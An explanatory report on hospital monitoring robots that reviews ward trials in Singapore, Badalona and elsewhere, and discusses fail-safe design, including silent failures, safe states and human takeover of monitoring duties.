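# Fail-safe design and the division of roles between clinicians and robots in hospital monitoring

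## What do hospital monitoring robots do, and who works with them?

A monitoring robot is a mobile machine that collects information about patients' condition or safety and reports it to staff. Some of these robots take blood pressure or count breaths at the bedside. Others drive through a ward at night to check for empty beds, and some carry a camera and a screen so that a doctor elsewhere can examine a patient. All of them take on part of the observation round, which is nurses' scheduled visits to the beds on a ward to measure vital signs or check on patients. Vital signs are temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen saturation, which show how the body is coping.

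### Alter-Ego in Milan

Since spring 2026, the Maugeri hospital in Milan has been trying out a robot on a ward for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away control of the muscles. The robot, Alter-Ego, is about 120 cm tall, rolls on two wheels and has two arms with soft, jointed hands. The Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia and the University of Pisa developed it. A university statement of 20 May, which appears in ISPR's *ALTER-EGO robot in clinical trial to support care for ALS patients* (2026), described it as the first humanoid robot designed to support clinical staff in caring for such patients.

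In Alter-Ego's remote mode, as IIT explains, a clinician wears a visor, holds a joystick, sees through the robot's cameras and speaks through its loudspeaker. In semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, the robot welcomes patients, gives them information and presents simple questionnaires, such as the visual analogue scale, on which patients mark how bad their pain is.

Monitoring is a small part of the trial. The registry record, which SYFRAH reproduces, lists 40 experiments in four groups: telemedicine, deliveries, guidance for new patients, and monitoring. The monitoring group includes the pain scale and an exploratory function that uses speech recognition to detect words such as "pain", "help" and "thirst" and alert staff. According to the record, Alter-Ego is not a medical device under EU law because it neither diagnoses nor treats. That description fits delivering water bottles better than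 it fits detecting calls for help.

In June an operator was still driving the robot, but the team planned for it to operate autonomously from July. The Straits Times' *‘Alter-Ego’*, a report from the news agency AFP, followed a 31-year-old patient who entered his pain level on the screen on the robot's chest, which sent it straight to the ward's nurses. The fuller French text of the same report, Boursorama's *Un robot avec sourcils et mains, à la rencontre des patients* (2026), quotes the neurologist Rachele Piras as saying that carers will keep all tasks that involve touching a patient, and that nobody has considered letting the robot hand out pills, because nurses check many other things while they do it. Noticias RCN's *Así funciona ‘Alter Ego’, el robot que ya atiende pacientes* reports that the robot is also not designed to make clinical decisions.

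In August, Sky TG24's *Health, un robot umanoide per i pazienti con SLA* (2026) described a trial still under way, with early results on how well users accepted the robot. On 17 November, about two weeks after the planned end date in the registry, La Provincia Pavese's *Un robot in ospedale* placed the pilot at two Maugeri sites, Milan and Montescano, but gave no results. Both articles mention that the robot can be operated remotely or run autonomously, but neither makes clear whether the July switch took place or how much of the monitoring now runs without an operator.

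### The kinds of monitoring robot

Robots that measure vital signs differ mainly in whether they touch the patient. Xiaobei, a wheeled robot from a company that grew out of Westlake University in Hangzhou, uses a blood pressure cuff. The reporter 徐 (2026), in *山东小伙把家安在西湖大学对面 造了一个“机器人护士*, watched a test in which an elderly man in bed asked for a reading. A recorded voice told him to put his left hand on a rest, and the robot's arm brought the monitor to him. Within twenty seconds, the voice read out 126 over 78 while the value went into the record at the nurses' station.

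Other robots measure vital signs from a distance. Norbert takes them without contact and recognises people by camera, according to its maker's account in Infobae. It has a teddy bear's face and visits residents of care centres in New York and Chicago. In Taiwan, Xinying Hospital is testing a robot that looks like a robot vacuum cleaner. It follows a timetable through the hospital's nursing home, measures breathing and heart rate, and sends the values to the nursing record (聯合新聞網, *生命徵象機器人進駐護理之家 新營醫院翻轉長照巡房*).

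Patrol robots are meant to help wards that have too few nurses for regular patient checks. Developers of one such robot, Xiaobei, spent two months on a neurology ward where one or two nurses looked after more than 20 rooms at night. Nurses there must check patients on first-level care every hour and those on second-level care every two hours. If every room held a patient on hourly checks, a nurse working alone would have less than three minutes per room, even with no other work to do. On its night round, Xiaobei leaves its charger, steers past stretchers in the corridor and looks for empty beds. When it finds one, a red warning appears on the nurse's wristband and at the nurses' station, with the bed number and the words "location unknown".

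Such a warning indicates only that the patient is absent. The patient may be in the toilet or on the floor, so a nurse has to go and check. A patrolling robot also can monitor a room only while it is there. If it passes every hour, a patient who falls at a random moment waits half an hour on average for the next pass, and nearly an hour at worst.

Telepresence robots rely on a clinician to observe the patient. In *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration*, a survey of nursing robots, Wang, Chen and Xiao (2024) describe Vici, which has a high-definition screen and a camera for video calls. Staff can use it to help a patient without entering the room. Alter-Ego does the same job in its remote mode. This arrangement requires a stable connection and a person at the other end, so nobody is watching through the robot after the call ends.

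Several other hospital machines fall outside the definition. Delivery robots move medicines, specimens and linen, and whoever is waiting for a delivery usually notices if it is late. Surgical robots work on a patient in an operating theatre with a team standing by. Bedside monitors and room cameras do monitor patients, but they stay in one place and can watch one patient continuously, as can wearable sensors. These categories can overlap. Nurabot, from the Taiwanese electronics company Foxconn, mostly fetches supplies but can also help with night rounds, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI機器人護理師走入病房 掀醫療革命*.

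### How common they are in late 2026

Nobody seems to have counted the monitoring robots in hospitals. The available information comes from news reports, many of which repeat manufacturers' claims, and from reviews of research. There is still fairly consistent evidence that the robots hospitals buy or rent mostly carry things.

HCA Florida JFK Hospital in the United States has deployed robots for specimens, medicines and equipment, PYMNTS reported in October 2026. Serve Robotics expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital that runs Moxi, a robot that fetches and delivers supplies. The German company NEURA has launched a machine that moves empty beds. The company projects that each machine will return more than 1,300 staff hours a year to patient care, but no hospital has confirmed this figure yet. A children's hospital in Baoding, China, runs dozens of robots as guides and couriers,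 including five for pathology specimens, according to 人民網日本語版's *大忙しの病院のロボット「職員」* (2026). Four Dutch institutions use a delivery robot from the company Ambyon, according to IO+'s *A robot that 'makes' time* (2026).

Robots that face patients are at an earlier stage. Xiaobei was due to start at a Hangzhou hospital in the second half of 2026 at the earliest. The Xinying project is a clinical validation in a nursing home. Nurabot has spread from Taichung Veterans General Hospital to other Taiwanese hospitals, but nurses there are still hoping for it to recognise individual patients. idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026) describes MuRoC, a German project developing a ward robot for logistics that can also interact with patients. Telepresence is the most established of the three kinds because the COVID-19 pandemic pushed hospitals to use it for isolated patients, though it is uncertain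 how many still do.

The research literature has a similar gap. Mir, Nishwa and Lee (2026), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reviewed 17 studies: five on surgery, five on rehabilitation, four on telepresence and three on logistics. No category covers robots that measure vital signs on rounds or patrol for falls. This is partly because the review's criteria named those four fields as examples, so the missing category is weaker evidence of a research gap than it looks.

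Hospitals are adopting monitoring without robots faster than monitoring with them. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) describes a rollout that followed a pilot with fewer reported falls. Singapore's National University Hospital expects smartwatches to support up to 10 per cent of its inpatient vital signs monitoring over the coming year, according to The Straits Times' *NUH to introduce smartwatches for inpatient vital signs monitoring*. A hospital considering a monitoring robot is therefore also deciding whether to use a watch or a room sensor instead.

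### The people around the robot

The bedside nurse looks after a set of patients for a shift, normally takes their vital signs, and receives most alerts first. The charge nurse runs the ward, assigns patients to nurses, and moves staff when one part of the ward gets busy. If a robot stops partway through a round, the charge nurse can find someone to finish it.

Physicians diagnose and order treatment. At night one physician may cover several wards and be some minutes away. Many hospitals also have a rapid response team, a small group with intensive-care skills that staff can call to the ward when a patient deteriorates quickly.

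Clinical engineers and the manufacturer also work with the robots but rarely meet the patient. Clinical engineers are the hospital's technical staff, who test, maintain and repair its equipment. The manufacturer designs the robot, issues software updates and often provides remote support. A robot in remote mode also needs an operator, who may be a clinician, as in Alter-Ego's telemedicine sessions, or a technician.

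### One reading, from patient to response

Hospitals often turn vital signs into an early warning score, a single number that rises as the measurements move away from the normal range. In NEWS2, the version that British hospitals use, staff give points for the five vital signs, any extra oxygen, and the patient's level of consciousness. A patient who scores 5 or 6 needs an urgent review, and one who scores 7 or more needs an emergency response.

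Suppose a robot reaches a 74-year-old woman at three in the morning, two days after bowel surgery. She breathes 22 times a minute (2 points), her oxygen saturation is 95 per cent without extra oxygen (1), her pulse is 112 (2), her systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two figures, is 105 (1), and her temperature is 38.4 °C (1). She is awake and lucid (0), so her total score is 7. Seven steps have to work for her to benefit from this score.

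1. **Find and identify.** The robot drives to the bed and matches the person in it to a record, by camera in Norbert's case. An earlier machine in the survey by Wang and colleagues used short-range radio tags. If the woman has swapped beds with a neighbour and the robot relies on the bed number, her reading goes into the neighbour's record.
2. **Measure.** A thick blanket hides some of the movement of her chest, and the sensor counts 18 breaths instead of 22. Eighteen is normal and earns no points, so her total drops from 7 to 5. One wrong measurement has turned an emergency into an urgent review.
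3. **Check.** Software or a person decides whether to trust the value. In the Singapore hospital's smartwatch trial, nurses used standard bedside equipment to verify abnormal readings. That catches false alarms. It does not catch the 18 breaths, because a falsely normal value gives nobody a reason to look again.
4. **Transmit.** The robot sends the reading to the patient's record over the ward's wireless network. In a dead spot the reading stays on the robot, and the chart still shows the values from midnight.
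5. **Alert.** The system compares the score with its threshold and notifies someone. The failure here can be mundane: the alert goes to the wristband of a nurse who is on her break.
6. **Assess.** The bedside nurse goes to the woman, repeats the doubtful measurements and looks at her. Alarm fatigue can delay this step. The term means slower or weaker responses to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action, such as a night of empty-bed warnings about patients who were in the toilet.
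7. **Act.** The nurse calls the physician or the rapid response team. If the physician is busy with another patient, the call needs escalation, which means passing an alert to another or more senior person when it is unanswered or serious. Without an agreed next person to ring, the woman waits.

The robot and its software can carry out the first five steps, and clinicians the last two. An early mistake is hard to correct later, because a nurse who sees only a score of 5 cannot tell that it should have been 7.

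### Terms for a robot that fails

The failures above spoil one reading, but a robot can also stop monitoring altogether. This is most dangerous when the failure is silent, meaning that it produces no warning and staff believe monitoring continues. For example, if the microphone Alter-Ego uses for its listening function breaks, nurses receive no alerts, just as on a night when no patient calls for help. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or silence without enough checking, makes anyone less likely to notice the failure.

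Engineers commonly use two defences, heartbeats and runtime monitors. A heartbeat is a regular signal that a device sends to show it is working, and an alarm goes off if the signal stops. A runtime monitor is software that checks a system against stated rules while it runs, for instance that every bed on the list has a reading less than an hour old. A heartbeat would reveal a robot with a flat battery but could miss a broken microphone, because the rest of the robot would keep sending the signal.

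Designers call a system fail-safe if a failure leads to a safe state, a condition in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. During Xiaobei's corridor tests, one of its developers walked behind it with a laptop and kept a finger on the emergency stop key. Stopping the robot protects the people in the corridor but leaves the remaining beds unchecked. Those patients need a fallback, a person or technical system prepared to do the robot's task when it cannot. They also need a takeover, the transfer of monitoring from the robot to a named person, such as a nurse who knows that beds 9 to 20 are now her responsibility and when each patient last had a reading.

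## How well have monitoring robots worked on real wards?

In trials on working wards, monitoring robots have needed a lot of help from people. A robot that patrolled a ward near Barcelona got stuck about once every hour and a half, and all 14 of its fall alarms were false. The finger sensor on a robot that took vital signs in Singapore did not fit 60% of patients. These two trials deserve the most weight because they involved real patients and the researchers reported failures as well as successes. The other evidence consists of a study plan, two laboratory tests, and figures from Taiwanese hospitals and companies about robots that mostly fetch items and guide people.

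### Vital signs in Singapore

*An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a humanoid robot called Florence on a general medical ward at Alexandra Hospital between October 2021 and July 2022. Florence drove to the bed, recognised the patient's face and held out a platform with a finger sensor for blood oxygen, blood pressure and temperature. It also delivered medicines and refreshments. Each of the 67 patients tried it once, under supervision. The researchers analysed 390 videos, surveyed 53 of the patients and held group discussions with 11 nurses.

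The finger sensor failed to fit because patients placed their finger wrongly or had trouble leaning far enough forward to reach it. Florence also asked patients to score their pain. Half of them had to give their score at least twice before the robot registered it correctly, and 40% mistook the pain scale on the display for a touch screen. Half also reported long waits, which were caused by navigation errors and failures to detect a face.

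The patients in the trial should have found the robot, Florence, easy to use, because the trial accepted only English speakers without physical or cognitive impairments. Only 20 of the 67 were over 60, although older adults are the main group on such a ward. Three research assistants sent Florence out from the ward's workstation, which a nurse would have to do on an ordinary shift. Nurses in the discussions also asked who would register and photograph each new patient for the face recognition. One nurse manager suggested keeping Florence in a single bay with younger, English-speaking patients who could walk. This would make the robot easier to use but exclude many of the patients who most need monitoring.

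Most patients liked the robot anyway. In the survey, 83% were confident that it could do its tasks well, and patients tended to blame their own unfamiliarity for the trouble with the sensor. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the measurements worked. The nurses were more critical. One stepped in front of Florence to see what would happen, and it braked suddenly and tipped a little. Another pointed out that a patient at risk of falling might fall while reaching for the sensor. The nurses still thought measuring vital signs was the most promising of the robot's three tasks, even though Florence took longer to do it.

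Even if Florence had worked perfectly, it would have done only part of an observation round. Lim and colleagues list only oxygen saturation, blood pressure and temperature as its measurements. The 74-year-old woman described earlier scored 7 on NEWS2, but four of those points came from her breathing rate and pulse. On Florence's three measurements alone she would score 3, too low to trigger even an urgent review. A nurse would have to visit her to take the remaining measurements.

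Several years after Florence's trial, robots are still not routine everywhere in Singapore. *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* (2026) draws on interviews with nurses from four medical wards in a public hospital there. The hospital had tried assistive robots only on a small scale, so the nurses mostly described what they expected from the robots.

### Fall patrols near Barcelona

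*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (Gebellí and Ros, 2025) describes a much longer test at El Carme, a care centre in Badalona, next to Barcelona. The test put a wheeled robot called TIAGo on a ward for older patients with bone and joint problems, who often stay for weeks or months. PAL Robotics makes TIAGo and employs Gebellí. The ward's staff had spent eight months helping to design the system, and 31 nurses and nursing assistants took part in the final test. At night, three or four of them were on duty at a time.

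Staff used a phone app to choose the rooms and times for each round. TIAGo left its charger, stopped at set points in each room and turned its head to scan the room with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. Software located a person's hips and shoulders and estimated their height above the floor. If they were low enough, every phone received a fall alarm with an image, and whoever responded pressed a button to silence the other phones. For high-risk patients, staff could switch on two more alarms: one for a patient out of bed with no nurse nearby, and one for a closed door.

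The robot ran for five weeks, stopped for three and then ran for two more. In those seven weeks it made 641 rounds and 7,656 room inspections, and patrolled for 327.8 hours. An average round therefore took about half an hour and covered 12 rooms. Staff were available to help day and night, and they needed to be, as the robot's own log shows:

| Event | Number | Staff's verdict on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
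| Robot stuck, staff had to clear its path | 225 | not applicable |
| Emergency button pressed | 45 | not applicable |
| Full restart | 36 | not applicable |
| Fall alarm | 14 | 0 true, 14 false |
| Patient-out-of-bed alarm | 5 | 2 true, 3 false |
| Closed-door alarm | 68 | 28 true, 40 false |

The closed-door verdicts are the least reliable, because staff on some shifts at first mixed up the buttons for true and false alarms.

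TIAGo got stuck between four and five times a day. If clearing its path did not get it moving, staff pressed the emergency button to release the motors and pushed it back to its charger by hand. They did this most often in the first weeks. Any member of staff could do it, and Gebellí and Ros write that it took little time. But staff had to free the robot more than a hundred times for each patient it correctly found out of bed.

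The fall detection did no better. Staff had asked for a system that would raise too many alarms rather than miss a fall, so some false alarms were expected. But three patients fell during the test, and the robot detected none of the falls because it was either idle or in another room. It patrolled for an average of 6.7 hours a day and was charging or paused the rest of the time. It also checked for falls only at set points inside rooms, so it would have missed one in the corridor. It might have missed falls even in the right room, since it did not react when a staff member lay down on the floor to test it. Gebellí and Ros trace most detection errors to poor or missing depth measurements, which the software needs to work out how high a person is above the floor.

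After the fifth week, a hardware fault disabled the robot. The repair coincided with the researchers' holiday, and the ward went without the robot for three weeks. An absence this long is a different problem for a ward than a short breakdown during a shift, which a nurse can cover with an extra round.

Gebellí and Ros conclude that the system was robust enough for long-term autonomous operation. That conclusion is generous, because the robot needed rescuing several times a day, and they also describe it as a prototype that needs more work. Their best evidence is that staff kept using it. Usability ratings fell significantly in the first two weeks, and reported use dropped around the time when patients and staff from a palliative care unit moved onto the ward, but both later recovered. However, one participant admitted to using the robot "because we have to", and others may also have felt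 pressure to use it, since the hospital's management backed the project and researchers visited every week with questionnaires.

Staff also drew more reassurance from the robot than its results justified. Several said that it gave them peace of mind, and one remarked, "We cannot be there all night, but the robot can". Gebellí and Ros call this a placebo effect. They also tested what staff knew about the robot, such as how it detected a standing person. By the tenth week, staff rated their own understanding significantly higher than their answers warranted. A nurse in the Florence trial hoped that nurses could concentrate on other work while a robot watched the patients. That would be reasonable if the robot reliably noticed falls, but with TIAGo it could have led to automation bias, although the study did not test whether staff checked on patients less.

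### Laboratory tests and a study plan

Laboratory tests can miss faults that matter on a ward. During long patrols in Badalona, TIAGo's camera sometimes stopped delivering images at the right rate, and the robot had to interrupt its round to restart the camera. Gebellí and Ros had not seen such faults in the laboratory, where the robot never ran for long enough.

The results for the ward-round robot from Bern should be read with caution because they come from a simulated ward. In *Development of an Assistance Robot for Fall Detection and Reporting*, Pfyffer, Amrein and Bürkle (2025) report testing the robot in a university laboratory fitted out with corridors, patient rooms and a nursing station. Volunteers fell on purpose or lay on the floor, and the robot sent alerts to a simulated hospital records system. The alerts arrived in a standard format that real record systems can read, which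 is a useful result.

The robot's image software reached an F1 score of 0.81. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real falls that the software finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Two very different robots could both score 0.81. With a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.96, a robot would miss 4 falls in 100 and raise many false alarms. With the two values swapped, it would miss 30 falls in 100 and raise few false alarms. A ward would much prefer the first. Pfyffer and colleagues accept that 0.81 is too low for clinical use and suggest that medical AI often needs more than 0.90, but that target doesn't specify how many falls the robot may miss either.

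*Beyond Detection* (Hunt, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Nottingham system designed to prevent falls using two fixed thermal cameras and two robots. In a mock ward, the cameras did the monitoring. When they detected someone starting to get out of bed, a wheeled robot told the person to stay there, drove over and asked what they needed. It then collected the item, such as a bottle of water, from a robot arm on a table.

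Sixteen students, with an average age of 22, each made 15 attempts, five of which were meant to trick the system into expecting an exit. The system caught every real exit and was right 79.65% of the time overall, so all its errors were false alarms. If that figure covers these attempts, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that raised the alarm every time would have been right in two thirds of them.

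Hunt and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when a robot answers them instead of a nurse. This depends on the robot reaching the bed properly, which it often failed to do. Each student went through the full sequence three times, and the researchers counted 66 operational errors across the 48 runs. Most occurred because the robot stopped too far away while avoiding the student's legs or a nearby armchair. A frail patient already sitting on the edge of the bed may stand up before the robot tries again.

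The nursing-home study is only a plan so far. *Robots in Nursing Homes* (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025) proposes sending a Temi robot with an infrared camera around three dementia units in Rhode Island during evening and night shifts. It would visit most rooms once or twice an hour, and two or three times an hour if the resident falls often. If it found someone on the floor or getting out of bed, a tablet at the nurses' station would ring, and staff could look through the robot's camera and talk to the resident. Malinsky works for the company developing the system.

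Under the plan, the robot should detect at least 95% of falls, and no more than 10% of its alerts should be false. It should also find more than 30% of the detected falls before staff do. These targets are ambitious, given that every fall alarm in Badalona was false. The plan also relies on doors always staying open, but TIAGo regularly met closed ones.

Even if the robot does well, the study will probably be too small to confirm the main target. To show with 95% confidence that a robot detects at least 95% of falls, researchers would need to see it detect 59 in a row. The plan covers 110 residents for three months and cites an average of 1.7 falls per nursing-home resident a year, which gives about 47 falls. A quarter to a third of those would happen outside residents' rooms, and others during the day, when the robot does not patrol. People with dementia fall more often than average, so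 the number could be higher. The larger follow-up Malinsky and colleagues are considering, with 1,000 residents over six months, would have a much better chance of confirming the target.

### Taiwan in 2026

Taiwanese hospitals are using more nursing robots, but the results they have released include little about monitoring. Foxconn's Nurabot completed its field validation at Taichung Veterans General Hospital in 2025, according to TVBS News. It carried wound-care kits and health leaflets to the bedside on one ward there, 聯合新聞網 reported. In late November 2026, 聯合新聞網 reported that the robot helps deliver chemotherapy drugs at Taipei Veterans General Hospital and uses biometric checks to match the patient, the prescription and the nurse.

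NVIDIA's customer story *Foxconn Brings Physical AI to Smart Hospitals* reports that Nurabot, which uses NVIDIA technology, cut nurses' workload by 30%. It gives no study design or number of nurses. In 聯合新聞網, Foxconn estimates a cut of up to 30%, so NVIDIA's story presents the upper end of an estimate as a result. Both accounts also mention savings of two to three hours a day.

NVIDIA also puts the accuracy of Nurabot's navigation at 98%, without explaining what counts as a success. If it means that 98 out of 100 trips succeed, that would be good for deliveries, but a monitoring robot makes many trips in a row. With a 2% chance of trouble on the way to each room, a robot visiting 12 rooms would run into a problem on about one round in five.

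China Medical University Hospital in Taichung has released more detailed figures for its robot Aibao. In December 2026, 聯合新聞網 reported the hospital's claim that three of these robots had completed 10,249 tasks in 52 days on two wards with 101 beds, saving an estimated 23 hours of nursing time a day. That is about 197 tasks a day, with seven minutes saved on each. A saving of seven minutes is believable for a trip to a distant storeroom, but less so for taking meal orders or answering health questions, which 聯合新聞網 says Aibao does alongside carrying supplies at the affiliated Asia University Hospital. The figures also leave out any time nurses spent helping the robots.

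Aibao does not yet detect falls. The hospital plans to add fall detection in a second generation, due in mid-2027 at the earliest. Chen Shih-an, an official at Taichung Veterans General Hospital, told the Taipei Times (2025) of a similar sequence: first Nurabot, then a robot for the operating theatre, and only then robots that give clinical assistance.

National Taiwan University Hospital planned a more formal trial, with 160 participants. The registry entry that Syfrah (2025) reproduces describes a robot that shows patients around, plays educational videos and reminds them how to prepare for examinations. The trial has no control group, and its main measure is nurses' stress before and after. It was due to end in March 2026, but the entry dates from May 2025 and contains no results. Even with results, we would learn little about monitoring, because the trial asks patients to accept the robot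 only for tasks that "do not involve patient safety".

### When staff stop using a robot

The staff in Badalona kept rescuing TIAGo, but staff elsewhere have lost patience with their robots. In *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 studies of how hospital employees experience many kinds of robots. In one Danish study, staff found that robots did not follow instructions. "If I want something done, I will do it myself," one said. Staff went back to doing the tasks themselves and refused to use the robots again.

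Five of the 40 studies reviewed by Rasmussen and colleagues linked robots to more work and more errors. The reviewers have high confidence in this finding, but it applies only loosely to monitoring, because three of the five studies dealt with pharmacy or medicine-delivery robots and a fourth asked children's nurses about robots they might use in future. Three studies described frustration with breakdowns, and the reviewers have moderate confidence in that finding. They have low confidence in the finding that staff saw robots as unreliable and felt uncomfortable using them, which came from only two studies.

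However, in four of the review's studies, staff were willing to put up with a robot's flaws if it was useful enough, and in nine, initial scepticism faded as they got to know it. Staff can therefore tolerate a fair number of faults if they see some benefit. The benefit is easier to see with deliveries, because a nurse can see that the box has arrived. A patrol robot helps by finding a fall early, but on most rounds it finds nothing. In Badalona, the person who lay down on the floor to test TIAGo no longer had confidence in it afterwards.

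Staff may stop responding to a monitoring robot while it continues its rounds. This is harder to notice than when they give up on a delivery robot and someone has to walk to the storeroom instead. False alarms can also lead staff to stop responding, through alarm fatigue. None of the studies in Singapore, Badalona, Bern or Nottingham tested whether staff responded more slowly as false alarms accumulated.

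### Missed patients and slow takeovers

Neither ward trial measured missed deterioration, meaning patients who got worse without the robot prompting anyone to act. Measuring it requires a second observer. In Singapore, for example, a nurse could have repeated each of Florence's measurements a few minutes later to count the patients whom the robot wrongly recorded as normal. Lim and colleagues report no such comparison. Fifteen patients told the researchers they had noticed no difference between the robot's measurements and a nurse's, but patients cannot tell whether a blood pressure reading is right.

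TIAGo took no vital signs, so falls were the most serious events it could miss. Gebellí and Ros do not report how long the three patients lay on the floor or who found them. Those times would show whether more frequent patrols could have helped. If a nurse arrived within two minutes, even a perfect robot patrolling every half hour would usually have come too late to help.

Nobody measured the time to human takeover either. TIAGo got stuck 225 times, and researchers could have recorded how long it took each time for a nurse to take responsibility for the rooms left on its list. The app logged when each alarm started and who dealt with it, so some of the data may already exist. But the person who dealt with an alarm may only have moved a trolley out of the robot's way, without taking over its room checks. TIAGo inspected a room about every two and a half minutes on average, so a 20-minute stop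 meant that about eight room checks were late or missed.

How much those eight checks matter depends on whether the nurses were still checking patients themselves. One participant called TIAGo an additional monitoring tool. If all the nurses treated it that way and kept up their own rounds, a stuck robot left patients no worse off than before it came. Another participant said it eased the workload at busy times, which could mean some nurses had started leaving checks to it. Gebellí and Ros did not record how often nurses looked in on patients with and without the robot, even though the three-week breakdown gave them a chance to compare.

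## What does fail-safe mean for a machine whose job is to watch?

After staff in Badalona pressed TIAGo's emergency button and pushed the robot back to its charger, it could no longer run into anyone, so it had failed safely in the usual engineering sense. But it had also stopped looking for patients on the floor, and pressing the button did not provide another way to find them.

Most machines can fail safely by stopping. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of AI models for factory robots, lists as one criterion for readiness that a robot should put safety ahead of finishing its task after a critical fault. That makes sense for a robot fitting a car door, but a monitoring robot's task is itself a safety measure, so abandoning it can harm patients.

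Most writing on how machines should fail is about cars and industrial robots. Applying it to a hospital ward is reasoning by analogy, because the trials in Singapore and Badalona recorded failures as they occurred but did not compare ways of handling them.

### Two hazards and two safe states

ISO 12100, the general standard on the safety of machinery, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes the chain of events behind this definition. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation exposes a person to the hazard, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. In a collision, the hazard is a heavy moving robot, the hazardous situation is a patient with a walking frame stepping into its path, and the harm is a broken hip. Stopping the robot in time prevents the injury.

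A man who is bleeding internally after an operation is in danger whether or not the ward has a robot. The robot adds to the danger only if staff count on it to detect the bleeding and it doesn't. An engineer who lists the parts of the machine that could hurt someone will miss this hazard.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands in a system, is more likely to reveal such an omission. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, explains that STPA considers commands a controller fails to give, as well as those it gives unsafely, at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time. If the robot's software never sends it to bed 14, that omission should be listed as an unsafe action, even though nothing moved.

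*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Marie Farrell and colleagues, draws a related distinction from computer science between safety, "something bad never happens", and liveness, "something good will eventually happen". It also describes passive safety, which means that a system remains safe if it does nothing. A parked robot is passively safe as far as collisions go. Its monitoring looks more like liveness, but each check on a ward has a deadline, so "eventually" is too weak. Adding the deadline turns the duty into a safety property, such as "no patient goes more than four hours without a reading". A parked robot violates that property when the first deadline passes, unless someone else takes the reading.

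*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, notes that standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, evaluate physical behaviour, including collision forces and emergency stops. Such an assessment can show a hospital whether a robot brakes in time, but not what happens to the patients it no longer visits after it stops.

The two hazards therefore need separate safe states. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". The paper adds that engineers often have to consider neighbouring systems to judge this. If an automated car pulls over after a fault, for example, other road users may have to adapt to it. For a robot on a ward, this means considering the nurses and any other monitoring the patients have.

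| | Collision | Unwatched patients |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Anyone near the robot | Every patient still on its list |
| Effect of stopping | Removes most of the risk at once | Starts the risk, which grows until someone checks |
| Safe state | Robot still, out of the way and not holding anyone | A named person or another device has taken over, with the last readings to hand |
| Can the robot reach it alone? | Usually | No, it can only raise the alarm |

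The last row matters most for design. A manufacturer can build the first safe state into the robot, but the second is a condition of the whole ward. It depends on a prepared fallback and a completed takeover, so no robot can be fail-safe in this sense when it is delivered.

### Where the two conflict

Suppose the robot detects a motor fault and locks its wheels in a doorway just as the resuscitation team is running to a patient in cardiac arrest. The robot will not hit anyone, but the team loses time moving it. A robot that gets stuck as often as TIAGo did will sometimes get stuck in someone's way.

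*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) addresses a similar problem for robots that walk. A humanoid falls over if its power is cut in mid-stride, so it needs to reach a stable position first. The paper takes its principle from cars: after a fault, a system should move to a condition with acceptable remaining risk, such as being stopped at the side of the road, rather than only disable its motors. A ward robot could likewise use whatever movement it has left to clear the doorway before it stops. If it cannot move at all, one person should be able to release the wheels and push it aside. The wheels should still lock by default, because a robot that rolls freely after a power failure is dangerous on a ramp.

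The choice is harder when the robot can still work, but less safely. Say one of its obstacle sensors fails at three in the morning with 12 beds left. If it stops, a nurse who may already be busy has to take over 12 patients. If it continues at a third of its normal speed, it carries only a ninth of the energy into any collision, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Continuing slowly may be the lower risk overall, provided the robot can still detect people in its path, because low speed alone does little to protect a patient lying on the floor in front of it.

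Losing the wireless network poses the opposite problem, since the robot can still move but can't report. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a mine-inspection project in which a drone that runs into trouble, such as a lost signal, retraces its path and lands. A ward robot could also drive back to where it last had a connection and send its stored readings from there. This would delay the next bed by a few minutes. If the robot carries on instead, it may measure every patient on time while an alarming value from the first bed goes unreported.

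The way a robot restarts can also reduce one hazard while increasing another. Some of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues review require a system to stay in its safe state until someone takes a further step, such as resetting it. This protects a nurse who is kneeling in front of the robot to free a cable from its wheels, but it also leaves the robot idle after a harmless two-second software fault until someone comes to reset it. Automatic restarts shorten the gap in monitoring, but the designer has to be sure that nobody is touching the robot when it restarts.

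None of these conflicts has a single right answer for every ward, but the designer can settle each one with staff in advance so that the robot's behaviour doesn't surprise the people who have to deal with it.

### Fail-silent, fail-operational and graceful degradation

Engineers use several terms for how a system behaves after a fault, and they don't use them consistently. Stolte and colleagues reviewed dozens of publications, found that definitions overlapped or contradicted each other, and proposed a stricter scheme. It starts from a fault combination *f*, meaning one or more faults present at the same time, and assigns it a value *o(f)*:

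- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function;
- *o(f)* = 0 if the system is in a safe state but no longer provides its function;
- *o(f)* = −1 in all other cases.

When the value is 1, a further comparison shows whether the system still performs as well as it would without the fault. Applied to a robot that measures vital signs, the scheme gives four types of behaviour:

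| Behaviour | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1, full performance | A second oxygen sensor takes over, and every reading is correct and on time |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1, reduced performance | The robot slows down, and readings come later but within a limit that the ward has accepted |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | The robot parks, an alarm sounds, and a nurse takes over its beds |
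| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | The robot keeps reporting wrong values, and nobody notices |

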